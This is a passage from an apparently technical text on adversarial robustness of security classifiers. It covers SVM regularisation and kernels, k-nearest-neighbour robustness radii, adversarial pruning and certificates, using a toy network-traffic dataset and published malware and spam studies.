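| 5.2 or more | (2.8, −1.6) | −5 | 0.62 | 0.68 | none |
| 1 | (1.17, −0.67) | −2.67 | 1.49 | 0.25 | (5,5) |
| 0.05 | (0.28, 0.11) | −1.39 | 6.69 | 3.18 | (6,8) |

At C = 1, the SVM widens the margin with the smallest penalty by letting the malicious record (5,5) violate it and keeping the stray record on the benign side. The margin more than doubles, but (6,6) ends up closer to the boundary than before. At C = 0.05, the stray record no longer outweighs the others, so the weight on volume becomes positive again and the radius recovers most of its original value.

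The classifier then treats (6,8) as malicious. This is an improvement if the label was wrong, but if the record was a real backup, similar backups will raise false alarms. When C allows violations, a wide margin doesn't guarantee a large radius for any particular record, so the defender should try several values of C and measure the radii each time. Changing C may well have little effect, as Biggio and colleagues found no significant difference between C = 0.1, 1 and 100 in their PDF test.

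### Regularisation as protection against shifted records

A term that penalises large weights is a regulariser, and its usual purpose is to improve accuracy on new data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also amounts to protection against a certain adversary. This adversary sees the chosen boundary and then shifts the training records to increase the hinge loss. The lengths of all the shifts together may not exceed a budget c. Choosing w and b to minimise the loss after the worst possible shifts is the same problem as minimising

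c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

on the original records. An ordinary SVM penalises ½‖w‖² rather than ‖w‖, but this only changes which constant gives which solution.

The proof has two halves, and the small dataset can illustrate both. The example keeps the original boundary, with ‖w‖ = 0.4, adds the stray benign record (6,8) on its wrong side, and gives the adversary a budget of c = 1. Shifting a record by one unit changes its score by at most 0.4, and the hinge loss never changes faster than the score. Therefore, however the adversary divides the budget among the records, the total loss rises by at most 0.4, which is the upper bound c‖w‖.

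The other half of the proof shows that the adversary can reach that bound. Moving (7,4) by the one unit allowed would raise the loss by only 0.24, because that record scores 1.16 and adds no loss until its score falls below 1. But (6,8) is already on the wrong side, so moving it one unit further from the boundary raises the loss by the full 0.4. Whenever some record is on the wrong side, the worst-case increase is exactly c‖w‖. If no flat boundary separates the classes, every possible boundary leaves some record on the wrong side, so the two problems have the same objective and hence the same solution.

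The theorem's guarantee is limited because its budget c covers the whole training set. With 100,000 records, each can move by only c/100,000 on average. Xu and colleagues point out that letting all m records move by c would require a penalty up to m times as large. The abstract of Ginodi's thesis describes an adversary who can move points within a ball of fixed radius, but the formula in the thesis uses the shared budget. The theorem also concerns the total loss on training records, so a solution that is optimal in this sense can still leave a particular malicious record right beside the boundary.

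The best penalty on w also depends on the type of shift. Penalising the ordinary length of w protects against shifts measured in ℓ2, which spread over many features. When an attacker alters a few features heavily, the shift is measured in ℓ1, and the matching penalty is the size of the largest weight. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) report in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, based on tests with spam and PDF malware, that matching the regulariser to the expected attack can greatly improve the security of linear classifiers.

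### Spreading the weights

Demontis and colleagues built a linear SVM to resist attackers who change few features. It minimises the usual soft-margin objective while keeping every weight between a lower and an upper limit. Adding or removing one yes-or-no feature changes the score by that feature's weight, so these limits restrict how far each change can move the score.

The effect is visible even with two features. If neither weight may exceed 2/7 ≈ 0.286, training on the six original records gives w = (0.286, 0.286) and b = −1.86. The ℓ1 radius of (6,6) rises from 4.875 to 5.5, because the attacker no longer has one heavy feature to exploit. The ℓ2 radius falls only from 3.90 to 3.89. With thousands of features the gain can be much larger, since an ordinary SVM may give a few of them far more weight than the rest.

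Demontis and colleagues tested the design on Drebin, the Android detector whose features Arp and colleagues also used. Their dataset had 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They ran the experiment ten times, each time training on 30,000 randomly chosen apps and keeping the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. The attacker knew the trained weights and could add any feature, but could remove only features found in the app's code, not those from the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions.

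At a false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features had changed. The SVM with limited weights fell to that level only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give 7.5. Most of the difference comes from the largest weight, which averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the limited one. It averaged about 1 in an older technique that averages 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features.

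They chose the limits by adding two terms, detection on unaltered apps and average detection under a simulated attack, and other defenders could use the same criterion. They gave the second term a weight of only 0.01 so that greater security would not reduce ordinary detection by much.

Limiting the weights slightly lowered detection when nobody was attacking and made the model harder to interpret. An ordinary SVM trained on Drebin's features gives noticeable weight to only a few of them, so an analyst can examine the main ones. The limited SVM gives similar weight to almost all 10,000. Demontis and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent, because when a few features explain the classifier's decision, an attacker also has only a few features to change.

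The selected limits also allowed larger weights for features typical of malware than for features typical of benign apps, so attacks on the limited SVM mostly removed features instead of adding them. Removing code without breaking an app is usually harder than adding code that never runs. The count of fifteen changes may therefore understate the effort needed, but the main attacks in this experiment altered feature vectors rather than working apps. After enough changes, malicious vectors became nearly identical to benign ones, and no learning method could have told them apart.

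Later work with real apps was less favourable to the limited SVM. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) tested an attack that modifies the apps themselves against both the ordinary and the limited SVM. Every modified app that the attack managed to produce evaded the SVM it targeted. Evading the limited SVM took more feature changes, but the modified apps differed little between the two targets. One change to an app can alter several features, so a larger distance in feature space doesn't necessarily mean more work for the attacker. The limited SVM also detected somewhat less malware than the ordinary one without an attack, as in the original experiment.

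*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found a related weakness in retraining. Versions of the Drebin SVM retrained on feature vectors altered by two attacks did not reliably recognise apps that had been altered directly. Limiting the weights is still an easy improvement against an attacker who can change only a few independent features, but the figure of fifteen does not necessarily mean fifteen separate pieces of work.

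### Curved boundaries and kernels

A flat boundary fails if malicious records surround benign ones, or if suspicious values lie in the middle of a feature's range. Since w is a weighted sum of training records, the linear score depends on the new record only through its products with the support vectors. An SVM can replace these products with a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two records are:

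g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

The RBF kernel is k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). Each malicious support vector raises the score of records near it, each benign one lowers it, and γ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. Training is still convex, but the model no longer has feature weights to read, and scoring a record means comparing it with every support vector.

There is no simple formula for the distance to a curved boundary either. Attackers and testers usually search for a nearby evasion by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the record a short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For the RBF kernel, the gradient is

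∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Descent pushes the record away from each malicious support vector and pulls it towards each benign one. Each push or pull grows with distance from the support vector, peaks at 1/√(2γ) and then fades. The peak is about 7.1 units away for γ = 0.01 but only 0.22 for γ = 10, so with a large γ the effect is negligible except very close to the support vector.

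### When the gradient leads the wrong way

An RBF SVM trained only on (2,1) and (5,5) learns the same straight boundary as the linear SVM if C is large enough to separate them. Symmetry then gives both records the same α and makes b zero, so the score is positive wherever (5,5) is closer than (2,1). The boundary is therefore the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two records, and (6,6) is exactly 3.9 from it for every value of γ.

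A gradient-descent attack behaves very differently as γ changes. At (6,6), the push away from (5,5) points up and to the right, because (5,5) lies between (6,6) and the boundary. The pull towards the benign record at (2,1) points down and to the left. With γ = 0.01, the kernel values are 0.98 for (5,5) and 0.66 for (2,1). The benign record is much farther away, which makes its pull stronger in this formula, so the attack moves towards the boundary.

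With γ = 0.1, the kernel values are 0.82 and 0.017. The pull is almost zero, and descent moves the record away from the boundary. Its score falls towards zero but never becomes negative, however far the record moves. With γ = 10, the direction is still wrong and the gradient is also practically zero. The direction reverses at about γ = 0.039.

| γ | Score of (6,6) | Length of gradient, divided by α | Descent from (6,6) | True ℓ2 radius |
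|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.058 | towards the boundary | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.21 | away from it | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | away from it | 3.9 |

This is gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker even though the decision boundary is as close as before. A small gradient is one sign of it, but the middle row shows that a large gradient can also be misleading. A tester who ran only this attack would wrongly report that raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 had made the classifier secure.

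Flat regions do not affect other searches. Moving (6,6) in a straight line towards the benign record (2,1) crosses the boundary after 3.902 units for every γ, which is almost the minimum distance. This search needs only one known benign record and the classifier's predictions. An attacker could also train a surrogate with γ = 0.01, follow its gradient and submit the result to the target. Biggio and colleagues foresaw flat regions and added a term to their attack that draws the altered record towards known benign ones.

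A proof can give a lower bound on the radius. A kernel SVM is linear in an implicit space, where moving a record by a distance d shifts it by √(2 − 2exp(−γd²)). Xu and colleagues use this kind of conversion to relate shifts in the two spaces. The score can change by at most this shift multiplied by the length of the weight vector in the implicit space. In the two-record example, the resulting lower bound on the radius of (6,6) is 3.47 for γ = 0.01, 1.39 for γ = 0.1 and less than a billionth for γ = 10. As γ rises, the attack finds nothing and the lower bound approaches zero, so the defender knows less about the classifier even though its boundary has not moved.

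### What happens far from the training data

All the kernel values approach zero far from the support vectors, so g(x) ≈ b and the classifier labels every record there by the sign of b. If b is negative, an attacker can evade detection by moving a record into any region without training data, even if the record doesn't resemble benign traffic. A positive b prevents this, but unfamiliar benign records then raise alarms.

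The class proportions in the training data strongly affect that sign. Suppose γ is so large that no training record has any noticeable similarity to another, and C is large enough to fit them all. Every malicious record must then score exactly 1 and every benign one −1. Together with the requirement that the α values of the two classes have equal sums, this gives

b = (number of malicious records − number of benign records) / (number of all records).

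With nine benign records for each malicious one, b is −0.8, so the classifier labels anything unlike its training data as benign. It would miss even unaltered malicious records unless they nearly matched a stored one. A lower threshold doesn't help much, because unfamiliar records all have practically the same score, whether they are malicious or benign.

A classifier is safer if its boundary encloses the benign records tightly and it treats empty regions as malicious, because the attacker then has to imitate benign behaviour. Biggio and colleagues recommend this but warn that it may increase false positives. Russu and colleagues moved towards such a boundary by penalising the two kinds of error differently during training and varying the kernel's settings. They found that the choice of kernel was crucial.

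### A low success rate that misled

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how γ affects gradient-descent attacks on real data. One of their datasets was Spambase, which describes 4,601 emails by 57 features. They trained RBF SVMs on 3,000 of the emails and counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's answer within 30 steps. As γ rose from 0.2 to 100, the success rate for disguising spam fell from 41.8% to 13.3%. Accuracy on unaltered emails was almost the same at both settings (91.3% and 91.4%). They also lowered C at the higher values of γ, but their tests suggested that C had much less effect.

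In these numbers, a larger γ appears to protect against gradient descent with no drawback, but it doesn't necessarily move the boundary farther away. Han and Rubinstein proposed predicting whether the attack will succeed, without running it, by counting the support vectors that have one of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ. Where few do, gradient descent tends to fail. This count is little guide to how close the boundary is, because 2/√γ shrinks as γ rises even if the boundary doesn't move. In the two-record example, where the support vectors are 5 apart, 2/√γ falls from 20 to 0.63 as γ rises from 0.01 to 10, while the radius of (6,6) stays at 3.9.

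The difference can be large, as in their own experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The classifier scores each of the ten digits and chooses the one with the highest score. Gradient descent lowers that score, but with a narrow kernel it often lowers the second-highest score too, so the classifier still chooses the same digit. With γ = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of images.

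Han and Rubinstein then designed an attack that lowers the ratio of the highest score to the runner-up. Shrinking both scores in the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attack looks for changes that raise the runner-up relative to the highest score. Success rose to 100% on SVMs with the same settings, including the two that gradient descent had rarely fooled. The average ℓ1 change was about 18, the same as in the few cases where gradient descent had worked. Success stayed at 100% for every γ they tried between 0.01 and 10. The results of the first attack had therefore greatly understated how easy the images were to disguise.

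The new attack was less effective on USPS, another set of digits, where it raised success from 38.2% to 71.2%. The second-highest score was always negative there, so lowering the ratio no longer reliably brought the top two scores closer together. Some of the remaining images may be hard to disguise, or a third attack might succeed on them.

The same method cannot settle the question for Spambase. In a two-class SVM, one class's score is the other's with the sign reversed, so their ratio is always −1 and the attack has no gradient to follow. The 13.3% figure is therefore only a lower bound on the share of spam that can be disguised within the 30 steps allowed. A defender who sees a similar figure after raising γ should repeat the test with an attack that does not use the model's gradient, such as a search towards known benign records, before concluding that the new setting offers any protection.

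## k-nearest neighbours: choosing k and the distance, and finding the nearest wrong answer

K-nearest neighbours (k-NN) has no weights or gradient, but with one neighbour a defender can still compute the exact distance from any record to the decision boundary, as with a linear SVM. However, a single mislabelled record can reduce that distance to almost nothing. Using more neighbours limits the effect of such a record but makes the exact distance impractical to compute on a large dataset.

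### The vote and the cells

The k training records nearest to x vote on its class, and the score is

g(x) = (malicious neighbours − benign neighbours) / k.

With k = 3, the neighbours of (6,6) in the six-record dataset are (6,5), (5,5) and (7,4), at distances of 1, 1.41 and 2.24. All three are malicious, so the score is 1. An odd k prevents ties.

With k = 1, each training record has a cell, the region closer to it than to any other training record. Under the ℓ2 distance, the points equally far from two records form a straight line (a flat surface when there are more than two features), so every cell has flat sides. The decision boundary consists of the sides between malicious and benign cells. The part nearest to (6,6) runs halfway between (5,5) and (2,1), the same as the linear SVM's boundary. Farther along, the k-NN boundary bends as other pairs of records become the closest. With k =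 3, each cell belongs to a set of three records and covers the region where those three are the nearest.

A small k lets every record shape the boundary, including records with wrong labels. A large k reduces the effect of these errors but can outvote a rare attack. If the training data contain only ten records of an attack and no other malicious records lie nearby, that attack loses every majority vote once k reaches 21. The defender should compare several values of k on validation records, at the same false-positive rate, and check detection of the rarest attacks separately.

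### Distances in many dimensions

The defender must choose a distance as well as k. Scaling and meaningless features affect k-NN more than the other two methods, as the section on preparing the data showed. Having many features causes another problem, even if every feature is useful and properly scaled.

Suppose each of d features is independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two random records then averages d/6, with a standard deviation of √(7d/180). With two features, the standard deviation is 84% of the average, so some records are much closer than others. With 100 features it is 12%, and with 10,000 it is about 1%. The nearest record is then hardly nearer than a typical one, and small random differences can determine which records count as the k nearest.

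Real features are seldom independent, which makes the problem milder. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, applied k-NN with k = 1 to the MNIST digits, each described by 784 pixel values, and it misclassified only 3.41% of them. The error rate on pictures of clothing was 23.47%.

### What storing the records offers and costs

K-NN needs no training, so an analyst can add a record of a new attack and the classifier uses it at once. A wrong label takes effect just as quickly. The analyst can also see why a record raised an alarm by looking at its neighbours. The neighbours of (6,6) are three earlier malicious records with similar numbers of failed connections and similar volumes. This explanation is less convincing when hundreds of other records are almost as close.

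Storing the records also creates a risk, because anyone who copies the classifier gets the traffic data in it. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) name slow searches on large datasets and low accuracy on most real-world data as the method's main drawbacks.

Approximate searches are faster than exact ones but may miss the true nearest records. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) considers an adversary who tries to make such a search fail by choosing each query based on earlier answers. This risk is separate from evasion. The distances calculated below assume an exact search.

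### Why the missing gradient is no protection

Inside a cell, a small change to a record leaves its nearest neighbours the same, so the score stays constant and its gradient is zero. Gradient descent then has no direction to follow. This is an extreme form of the gradient masking seen in SVMs with a large γ, and in both cases the gradient doesn't indicate how close the boundary is.

As with those SVMs, an attacker can instead follow the gradient of a smooth surrogate, here a classifier in which every training record votes with a weight that decreases with distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 correctly classified MNIST images with k = 1. The attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.62, close to the true minimum of 1.49. Moving each image in a straight line towards a nearby image of another digit, which requires no gradient, needed 1.85.

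### The exact radius with one neighbour

To evade a classifier with k = 1, a malicious record must enter the cell of a benign one. Wang, Liu and colleagues find the nearest such point by solving one small optimisation problem for each benign record b:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − m‖² for every malicious record m.

Here δ is the change to the record x. The condition requires the altered record to be at least as close to b as to any malicious record m. Expanding both sides cancels the squared terms in δ and leaves one linear condition for each m. Minimising the squared length of δ under these conditions is a quadratic program, which standard methods solve exactly. The robustness radius is the length of the smallest change found across all benign records.

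The defender can use one distance for the vote and another to measure the attacker's changes. The table uses ℓ2 for the vote and gives the smallest change to (6,6) in each of the three distances. Computing the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ columns requires linear programs instead of quadratic ones.

| Benign record to approach | ℓ2 change | ℓ1 change | ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 3.90 | 5.18 | 2.79 |
| (1,1) | 4.24 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
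| (0,2) | 4.29 | 5.00 | 3.13 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii, 3.90 and 2.79, are the same as for the linear SVM, but the ℓ1 radius is 5.00 instead of 4.875. The smallest ℓ1 change that evaded the SVM lowered only outbound volume. Here that would bring the record close to the malicious record (7,4), so the attacker instead lowers failed connections from 6 to 1 and approaches (0,2), the benign record farthest away in ℓ2.

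Wang, Liu and colleagues show that the straight-line distance towards a record of the other class can exceed the true radius by any factor, depending on the angle at which the line meets the boundary. Earlier work had assumed that the nearest evasion always lies on such a line. This is almost true for (6,6), as the straight-line search towards (2,1) in the previous section showed.

They also give a lower bound that needs only arithmetic. To get closer to b than to m, the record x must cross the surface halfway between them, which lies at a distance of

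(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − m‖²) / (2‖b − m‖),

or zero if this is negative. For b = (2,1) and m = (5,5), the result is (41 − 2)/10 = 3.9. The record must cross such a surface for every m, so the largest of these distances is a lower bound for b. The smallest bound over all benign records is a lower bound on the radius. In this example it is also 3.9, which proves that no smaller change can succeed.

The same bound saves computation on large datasets, because the defender can skip any record whose lower bound exceeds the size of the smallest evasion found so far. On MNIST, this reduced the number of quadratic programs from about 54,000 per image to an average of 2.5. Computing the exact radii of 100 images took three minutes.

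The exact results for k-NN can be compared with attacks on a neural network, whose true radii are much harder to compute. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks raised a convolutional network's error on MNIST from 1.07% to 81.68%. The error of k-NN with k = 1 rose from 3.41% to 27.06%, the highest that any attack within that limit could cause. On the clothing images, the error rates were similar, at 81.85% for the network and 78.25% for k-NN. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention no training to make the network robust, so these figures do not show how k-NN compares with a defended network.

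### One stray record and the choice of k

Adding the stray benign record (6,8) from the previous section puts a benign cell directly above (6,6). The cell's boundary runs halfway between (6,8) and the malicious record (6,5), at a volume of 6.5, so with k = 1 the radius of (6,6) falls from 3.9 to 0.5.

| k | ℓ2 radius of (6,6) | With one stray record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
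| 5 | 3.35 | 3.23 |

With k = 3, evasion requires two benign neighbours, and the stray record provides only one. The nearest evasion is at (2.6, 4.3) with or without the stray record. The two records nearest that point are the malicious (5,5) and the benign (2,1), and the benign (0,2) ties with the malicious (6,5) for third place. Any further step makes the vote two to one for benign.

A larger k is not always safer. Each class originally has only three records, so with k = 5 the vote covers nearly the whole dataset and depends less on which records are nearby. A k of 3 also doesn't protect against two strays. If a second benign record appears at (6,8), the radius for k = 3 drops to 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 for k = 1 with one stray.

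Outvoting the stray record risks the same false alarms as the SVM with C = 0.05. With k = 3, the classifier labels (6,8) itself malicious, because two of its three nearest records (including itself) are malicious.

### Too many cells to search

For k = 3, the six-record dataset has 20 possible sets of three neighbours, ten of them with a benign majority, so checking them all is easy. In general, n records have "n choose k" possible sets, which is about 170 trillion for 100,000 records and k = 3. Many of these sets have no cell because no point has exactly those neighbours, but an exhaustive search still has to rule them out.

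*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* therefore searches only nearby cells. Its method finds the cells containing the opposite-class training records closest to x, using 50 records in the experiments with k = 3. It then computes the point in each cell nearest to x and keeps the closest of these points. A tester should confirm how the model classifies points in each cell, since a cell that contains a stray benign record may still be classified as malicious.

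This search finds real evasions but can miss the nearest one. In the original dataset with k = 3, all three benign records lie in the same cell, where the three nearest neighbours are all benign. The closest point in that cell to (6,6) is 4.30 away. The nearest evasion is 3.80 away, in a cell that contains no training record, so the search never examines that cell.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, found a faster method. They choose a few nearby records of each class and use gradient descent to bring the altered record closer to those of the wrong class and farther from those of the right one. Every few steps, they update the chosen records and the distance that counts as near. They compared the two searches on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each:

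| k | Average ℓ2 change, nearby cells | Time | Average ℓ2 change, gradient descent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 2 hours | 2.75 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.99 | 11 hours | 2.97 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.25 | 44 hours | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

For k = 3 and k = 5, gradient descent found smaller changes in a tiny fraction of the time. Neither method proves that no smaller change exists, so a defender should run both if possible and keep the smaller change for each record.

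In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner ran k-NN on the internal values of a neural network and reported that it resisted attack better than the best published defences. This result was misleading because the attack they used was weak. A year later, they tested three combinations of k-NN and neural networks with a stronger attack, and none seemed more robust than a network trained on altered inputs without k-NN.

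Lower bounds remain easy to compute for any k. With k = 3, an attack succeeds only if at least two of the three nearest neighbours are benign, so at most one malicious record can be closer than those two. The defender therefore takes the second-largest halfway distance for each benign record, then the second-smallest of these values. For (6,6), this gives 3.80, the true radius. Adding the stray record lowers the bound to 3.54.

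On real data, the bounds are less conclusive. Wang, Liu and colleagues computed both on MNIST images of 0 and 8:

| k | Lower bound on average radius | Smallest average change found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

As k rises, the attack needs larger changes but the lower bound falls slightly. The true average for k = 9 could be anywhere between 2.18 and 3.79, so these results do not show whether nine neighbours are safer than one, although the attack results alone would suggest that they are.

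### What happens as the training data grow

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that, with a fixed k, more training data makes the classifier less robust wherever the classes overlap, meaning that records with the same features are sometimes malicious and sometimes benign. At such a point, the robustness radius shrinks towards zero as the number of training records n increases. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, so it does not directly cover yes-or-no features.

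The proof relies on chance clusters of benign records. Suppose 90% of the records in some region are malicious and 10% benign. The probability that most of the k training records nearest a given point are benign is 10% for k = 1, 2.8% for k = 3 and 0.9% for k = 5. As data accumulate, more separate groups of k neighbours fit within any distance of x, however short. Eventually, at least one group almost certainly has a benign majority, and the attacker needs only one. With a larger fixed k, this takes more data but still happens.

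Accuracy on unaltered records does not show that the radii are shrinking to zero. If the classes are mixed 90 to 10 everywhere, the Bayes optimal classifier, which labels every point with the class that is more common there, has an error rate R of 10%. With k = 1, the accuracy of nearest neighbours then approaches 1 − 2R(1 − R), or 82%.

In the second theorem, k grows with the data. If k is of the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of training records, the share of malicious records among the k neighbours is close to its true value across the whole feature space. This leaves no clusters formed by chance for an attacker to exploit, and the robustness of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier.

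For 100,000 records and 40 features, the formula gives about 6,800 neighbours. The theorem also multiplies this by an unspecified constant and divides it by Δ, which measures how far a region must be from an even mixture. Covering regions where at least 60% of records belong to one class requires a Δ of 0.1, which raises k to about 68,000 before multiplying by the constant. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high for practice and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough. Even with 6,800 neighbours, an isolated attack with fewer than 3,400 training records would lose every vote.

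The Bayes optimal classifier is also not always a good target. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) describe data with a single feature, along which the more common class alternates in narrow bands. The Bayes optimal classifier changes its answer within a distance r of every point, so its astuteness at that radius is zero, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an astuteness of one half.

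They also prove that overlap between the classes, rather than a small k, causes the lack of robustness. If the two classes are more than 2r apart, k-NN becomes accurate and robust at any radius just below r as the amount of data grows, even with k = 1.

### Adversarial pruning

If nearby records of opposite classes cause small radii, the defender can remove some of those records. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri did this for k = 1 but kept every record whose label its neighbours clearly supported. Adversarial pruning, by Yang and colleagues, drops that condition. It removes the fewest records needed to leave the classes at least 2r apart, then applies k-NN to the rest.

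To find those records, the defender links every malicious record to each benign record within 2r of it. The defender must remove at least one record from each linked pair. A matching is a set of links that share no records, so each link in it requires a separate removal. With two classes, the smallest number of removals equals the size of the largest matching, and fast algorithms find both the matching and the records to remove. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set of records to remove is computationally hard, though approximations exist.

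With r = 1.75, the stray benign record (6,8) is linked to (6,5) and (5,5), which are 3 and 3.16 units away. No other records of opposite classes are within 3.5 units of each other. Removing (6,8) breaks both links, and the radius of (6,6) with k = 1 rises from 0.5 back to 3.9.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine datasets, none of them from security. All features ranged from 0 to 1, and r was 0.3 in the ℓ∞ distance. With k = 1, pruning increased the average distance to the nearest evasion by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. Adversarial training here meant adding altered copies of the training records with their correct labels. It reduced that distance on eight of the nine datasets, probably because the copies place records of each class close to records of the other. With k = 3, pruning increased the distance found by the nearby-cell search by a factor of 1.13 to 3.31.

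The cost in accuracy varied widely. These are five of the results for k = 1:

| Dataset | Distance multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Training records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | 1.41 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 473 of 483 |
| digits 1 and 7 | 1.39 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 11,128 of 13,007 |
| halfmoon | 2.78 | 92.0% | 84.0% | 1,144 of 2,000 |
| fourclass | 3.09 | 100% | 75.0% | 453 of 662 |
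| diabetes | 4.69 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 379 of 568 |

The largest gain, on the diabetes data, is misleading. Pruning at r = 0.3 produced a classifier that scored 66.0%, which is no more accurate than giving every record the same label. A pruned classifier in another of the paper's tests on the same data did exactly that and also scored 66.0%. Classifiers that give every record the same label naturally have large radii.

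A smaller r can avoid much of the loss in accuracy. On halfmoon, r = 0.1 still multiplied the distance by 2.60 and reduced accuracy only to 91.5%, but on most of the other datasets it made little difference to distance or accuracy. The defender should try several values of r and reject any that lowers detection too much.

On security data, pruning can also delete every example of a rare attack, because it removes as few records as possible regardless of class. If the only ten records of an attack all lie within 2r of the same 1,000 benign records, the smallest removal deletes all ten. The defender should count the removals for each attack type before accepting a pruned dataset.

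When features are yes-or-no, coded as 0 or 1, any two different rows are exactly 1 apart under ℓ∞, so no choice of r separates near pairs from far ones. Yang and colleagues first convert such features into continuous ones. Another option is the ℓ1 distance, which counts how many features differ.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that, with enough data, pruning followed by k-NN reaches the highest astuteness any classifier could achieve at radius r, apart from an arbitrarily small reduction in the radius. The theorem requires k divided by the number of training points to approach zero as the data grows, which k = 1 satisfies, but it does not specify how much data is enough. In their test on two noisy, interlocking crescents of points, astuteness levelled off at about 0.8.

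### Certificates and prototypes

The triangle inequality gives an even simpler lower bound. When a record moves by δ, its distance to any other point changes by at most δ. With k = 1, the answer cannot change until the record has moved half the difference between its distances to the nearest benign and the nearest malicious record. For (6,6) in the original dataset, the bound is (6.40 − 1)/2 = 2.70, compared with the true radius of 3.90.

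*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends this bound to distances learned from data. A learned distance can give less weight to irrelevant features, but it may change faster than the record moves, so the theorem divides the bound by κ, a limit on how fast the distance can change. For larger k, the neighbours are guaranteed to stay the same if the record moves less than half the gap between its distances to the k-th and the next nearest record, divided by κ. This is often too cautious, because a neighbour can change without affecting the vote. With the stray record, k = 3 and ordinary distances, the guaranteed radius for (6,6) is only 0.12, although the true radius is 3.80.

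Nearest-prototype classifiers replace the training records with a few prototypes, or representative points, for each class and label each input by the nearest one. Since this is k-NN with k = 1 on a smaller set, the exact method still works. The simplest version uses the average of each class. In the six-record dataset, the averages are (1, 1.33) and (6, 4.67), and the radius of (6,6) is 3.74. Adding the stray record moves the benign average towards the malicious one and reduces the radius only to 2.59, compared with a drop from 3.9 to 0.5 when all the records are kept.

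In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) train the prototypes to increase a provable lower bound on the radius. On MNIST, they report better ℓ2 guarantees than those for neural networks. They also account for each feature's range, since an attacker cannot use a point outside it. This can increase the proven radius, but only when the nearest evasion, without this limit, would lie out of range.

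Their analysis also gives a reason to use ℓ2 to find the nearest prototype. The exact radius is then practical to compute whether the attacker's changes are measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. If the classifier uses ℓ∞, computing the exact radius is NP-hard in all three cases, so no known method scales to large problems. If it uses ℓ1, the calculation is practical only for changes measured in ℓ∞. A defender who expects an attacker to alter a few features heavily can therefore classify with ℓ2 and still compute exact radii in ℓ1.

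## Neural networks: training on tabular features, following the gradient, and adversarial training

Training a neural network requires a gradient, which k-nearest neighbours lacks in usable form. The calculation used to adjust the network's weights can also find, with almost no extra work, the changes to a malicious record that lower its score fastest. Attacks on networks are therefore quick to run, and a defender can train the network on the altered records, which is called adversarial training. Exact robustness radii are much harder to compute, so most published robustness figures for networks come from attacks.

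### Layers, loss and gradient descent

A feed-forward network passes the feature vector through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a simple function to the result. The usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, and the boundary would be as flat as a linear SVM's. With one hidden layer between the features and the output, the score is

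g(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x + cⱼ) + b,

where uⱼ and cⱼ are the weights and bias of hidden unit j, vⱼ is the weight that the output gives to that unit, and b is the output bias.

Two hidden units are enough for the six-record dataset. The following weights are set by hand, not trained:

g(x) = max(0, x₁ − 3) + max(0, x₂ − 3) − 2.

The three benign records score −2, (5,5) scores 2, and (6,5) and (7,4) score 3, so the network classifies all six correctly. The record to be disguised, (6,6), scores 4.

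Real training starts from random weights. It turns each score into a probability that the record is malicious, p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a malicious record and −ln(1 − p) for a benign one. Gradient descent then calculates how fast the total loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a short step in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation calculates these rates by working backwards from the output, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it.

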